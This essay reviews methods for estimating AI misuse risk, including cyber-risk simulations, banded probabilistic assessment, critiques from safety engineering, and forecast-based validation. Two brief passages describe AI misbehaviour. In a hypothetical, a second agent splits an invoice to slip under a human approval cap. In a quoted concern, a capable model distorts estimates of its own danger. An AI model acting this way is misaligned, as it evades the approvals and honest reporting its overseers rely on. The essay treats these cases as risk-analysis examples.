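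The human experts' estimates were not a firm standard either. Their average for total risk lay above the middle half of the simulated values, so at least three-quarters of the simulations fell below it and a minority of extreme values pulled it up. Experts who disagree with the group ought to give wider ranges, but they did not do so consistently, and the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their ranges varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert put a factor at a third of its no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Each of the nine experts supplies a ninth of the simulation, so a mistake like that can affect the result.

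The other eight scenarios are also somewhat circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score helped define the "current" level of AI, so the model was estimating how dangerous models like itself would be.

Other simplifications push the estimates in opposite directions. The team assumed that every attacker has full use of the AI and that defenders do not respond, which makes the totals too high. It also treated the number of attackers and their success rate as mostly unrelated, which makes the totals too low because easier crimes attract more criminals. Suppose 100 gangs succeed in 2% of attacks in one future, and 300 gangs succeed in 6% in another, equally likely future. If each gang attacks once, multiplying the average number of gangs by the average success rate gives eight successes, but the true average is ten.

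Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities. Those uses also need care as long as an artefact can help turn an increase into a decrease. For now, the study is most useful for showing which inputs people disagree about.

### Bands instead of estimates

SaferAI's analysts study a few scenarios closely, while Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues try to cover many roughly in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They adapt a method from nuclear power and aerospace, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

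The assessors work through a long list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one item at a time, imagine it as advanced as it could plausibly become while everything else stays the same, and write down what could go wrong. They have to consider harm from both competence, such as a well-planned fraud, and incompetence, such as a bad decision in a power plant. They trace each scenario forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm to the system, then assign it levels of severity and likelihood.

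| Severity level | Deaths | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 or more | The 9/11 attacks |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The levels also have equivalents in money, unemployment, environmental damage and other harms. The boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on) and rounding. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the series because it gave practical steps between levels, so the boundaries have no basis in accident data.

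There are nine likelihood levels. Level 8 covers probabilities of at least 1 in 10 over the period of the assessment, and each level below it is ten times less likely, down to level 1, which ends at 1 in 100 million. Level 0, for the practically impossible, covers probabilities from 1 in a trillion down. This leaves a gap between levels 1 and 0, so an event with a probability of 1 in 10 billion has no level.

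Assessors estimate the likelihood of a scenario by splitting it into steps, for example:

> P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1% gives a likelihood of 1 in 2,000, which is level 5. A standard table then converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

A band is a more honest way to express a rough guess than a figure like "1 in 2,000", but multiplying bands together greatly increases the uncertainty. If an assessor knows only that each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, which spans three levels.

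The likelihood table gives everyday examples to help assessors choose a level, but some are in the wrong band. It lists being dealt a straight flush in poker as more likely than four of a kind, when the chances are about 1 in 72,000 and 1 in 4,200 respectively. An assessor who relied on these examples could choose a likelihood that is off by one level.

If team members still disagree after discussion, the team uses the highest well-justified estimate, and it rates each part of the system by its worst scenario. These rules keep a serious risk from being hidden by an average. But they also give ten level-6 scenarios the same summary rating as one, and larger teams will tend to report higher risk simply because the maximum of more guesses tends to be higher. The tool that implements the method was still in early user testing, so nobody knows yet how closely two teams would agree on the same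 system.

| Input | Murray and colleagues | Wisakanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do | Measured with benchmarks | Measured where tests exist, otherwise judged |
| Attacks without AI | Partly recorded, partly judged | Not a separate step |
| How AI changes each factor or step | Judged by experts or a language model | Judged by the assessors |
| Severity | Past damage partly recorded, the effect of AI judged | Judged, with records or simulations where they exist |
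| Result | Calculated, in dollars per year | Looked up, as a level from 0 to 9 |

Neither method measures how capability leads to harm. A better benchmark would improve the first row of the table but not the third.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that estimating how likely a learned model is to fail remains an open problem. Khlaaf also held that engineers have to tie a hazard to a defined use. "The model gives wrong information" becomes a hazard only when someone specifies who relies on the information and for what. A general-purpose model has no defined use, so its developer cannot list its hazards, let alone estimate their probabilities.

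SaferAI's method partly avoids this objection. Each scenario defines a use, with a specific kind of attacker and target, and the probabilities concern people's success at crimes they already commit. An analyst who knows roughly how often ransomware succeeds today can use that rate as a baseline. The objection still applies to the model as a whole, because an analyst can infer little from nine defined uses about the thousands that nobody has defined. It is strongest for loss of control, where the harm comes from the model's own behaviour. The analyst then does need the probability that a learned model fails, and has no earlier crimes to use as a baseline.

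Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects more generally to this kind of arithmetic. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she argued that many accidents in complex systems happen because parts interact in ways nobody intended, even though each part does what its designers required. Suppose the AI agent that pays the company's bills needs a person's approval for any payment over $10,000. The company adds a second agent to clear delays, and the second agent splits a $50,000 invoice into five payments of $10,000. The first agent pays all five without asking anyone. Neither agent has violated a requirement, so an analyst who multiplied their failure rates would have missed the accident.

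An analyst can add this interaction to the model once someone has thought of it. In their more thorough assessments, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors go through pairs of system features to look for such interactions. But 100 features make 4,950 pairs, and accidents can involve more than two features. Leveson instead looks for ways control over the system could break down, then writes constraints to prevent them. For example, the company can test the constraint "No agent shall split an invoice without approval" without knowing how often agents would otherwise try to split one.

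This is a good way to find hazards that a list of component failures would miss, and it suits systems of agents particularly well. But a regulator can't use it to judge whether a risk is large enough to justify delaying a release. The complaint also applies less to numbers taken from whole events. If one ransomware attack in twenty succeeds, that rate already reflects every interaction between the attackers' tools and the victims' defences. The problem arises when analysts break the rate into steps and guess how AI will change each one.

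Bloomfield and Rushby would assume that the model may do anything and focus on the independent guards around it, such as the $10,000 cap on the payment agent's account. Guards work when the harm has to pass through something the developer or customer controls, but much misuse does not. An attacker can use a model's instructions for an attack somewhere else, and criminals who download a model and run it themselves can remove any guard that came with it. A filter on a chatbot's answers is still worth having, although it is usually another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is therefore better for an agent with limited powers, while estimates like SaferAI's are hard to avoid for advice that anyone can use anywhere.

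### What 22 experts left open

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how far these methods can go. Its authors include people who developed both SaferAI's method and the banded one, so it isn't an outside review, but their involvement makes its long list of unsolved problems more persuasive.

The participants did not agree on how to structure a risk model. Fault trees, event trees and several other diagrams are candidates, and results from different kinds are hard to compare. Adding factors to make a risk model more detailed can also make it worse. Five factors have ten possible pairwise links and ten factors have 45, so most analysts assume the factors are independent. That assumption is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at others.

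Some members of the team have proposed using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probabilities for each factor depend on the factors that feed into it. The networks can include defenders as well as attackers. But somebody has to estimate all the probabilities, and a yes-or-no factor needs eight of them if it has three yes-or-no inputs and 1,024 if it has ten. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers responding to defenders who are responding to them.

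Many participants expected to need several models. If models with different assumptions all rank the same safeguard first, a company can reasonably start with it, even if the models' estimates of total damage differ widely. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models rely on the same experts or data, since they may all be wrong in the same way.

The evidence going into the risk models is poor. Records of security flaws and attacks seldom show whether AI was involved. As more criminals adopt AI, it will become harder to observe what they would have achieved without it, so the baseline will rest on increasingly old data. Few people know both AI and the relevant field well enough to fill these gaps. Language models could stand in for the missing experts, but Jackson and colleagues warn that a capable model might have reasons to distort an estimate of how dangerous such models are.

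No set of scenarios covers everything, so several participants thought that current models estimate a lower bound on total risk. If the risk from the included scenarios alone exceeds the regulator's limit, and the estimates are sound, the AI system fails. If it falls below the limit, the result is undecided, because the missing scenarios might push the total over.

The group was also unsure how often to update a risk model. Most favoured updating it when something relevant changes, such as when a much more capable AI model is released or a new kind of attack appears, rather than only on fixed dates. Analysts can do this only if they have written down every assumption and the evidence for it.

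Checking whether a risk model is right is harder still. An insurer can compare its flood model with a century of floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Analysts can at least vary each input and see how much the estimate changes. In a model that multiplies its factors, doubling any factor doubles the total, so a factor that could be ten times higher or lower than the best guess deserves more research than one that could be off by a fifth. This shows which uncertainties affect the estimate most, but the estimate could be wrong even if it barely changes.

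### Forecasts as tests of a risk model

One way to test a risk model is to use it to predict something researchers can observe soon, and to record the prediction beforehand. Otherwise, a model with ten uncertain factors can fit almost any outcome, because its makers can adjust a factor afterwards.

Murray and colleagues hope to do this with uplift studies. Suppose a risk model implies that novices with AI will complete a certain step of an attack at least 35% of the time, compared with 20% without it. Researchers publish that forecast, recruit 200 volunteers and give a random half the AI. Everyone attempts the step on a closed practice network. By a rule fixed in advance, the forecast is right if the whole 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate lies above 35%, wrong if it all lies below, and undecided otherwise.

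| Successes among 100 people with AI | 95% confidence interval | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 17% to 33% | Wrong |
| 41 | 32% to 51% | Undecided |
| 48 | 38% to 58% | Right |

The forecast is now a testable requirement on the risk model. The group without AI also tests the baseline, which would be wrong if that group's success rate were far from 20%.

Analysts can also use a series of forecasts to test the experts. If an expert gives 20 ranges with 80% confidence, about 16 should contain the true value. If only nine do, and the forecasts are independent, the chance of doing that poorly by bad luck alone is less than 1 in 1,000. Analysts could then widen that expert's ranges or give them less weight.

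Jackson and colleagues use the term "partial validation" for studies that each check one piece of the risk model. A correct forecast for one step doesn't show how many gangs will attack next year or how much damage they will do. The volunteers in such studies also aren't criminals, and researchers can't recruit a foreign intelligence service to measure how much AI helps it.

For the remaining factors, the evidence has to come from real attacks. One of SaferAI's models predicts that ransomware gangs at a certain skill level will each carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If AI reaches that level and the number of attacks per gang hardly changes, the model probably needs revising.

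An increase in attacks would be harder to interpret. Recorded attacks might rise because ransoms have gone up or because victims report more of them, and better defences could hide a real effect of AI. AI capabilities and crime statistics both keep changing, so a forecast may be correct for the wrong reason. Murray and colleagues recommend recording how capable the best closed and the best downloadable AI models are at each point, because the two allow different uses and may affect the data differently.
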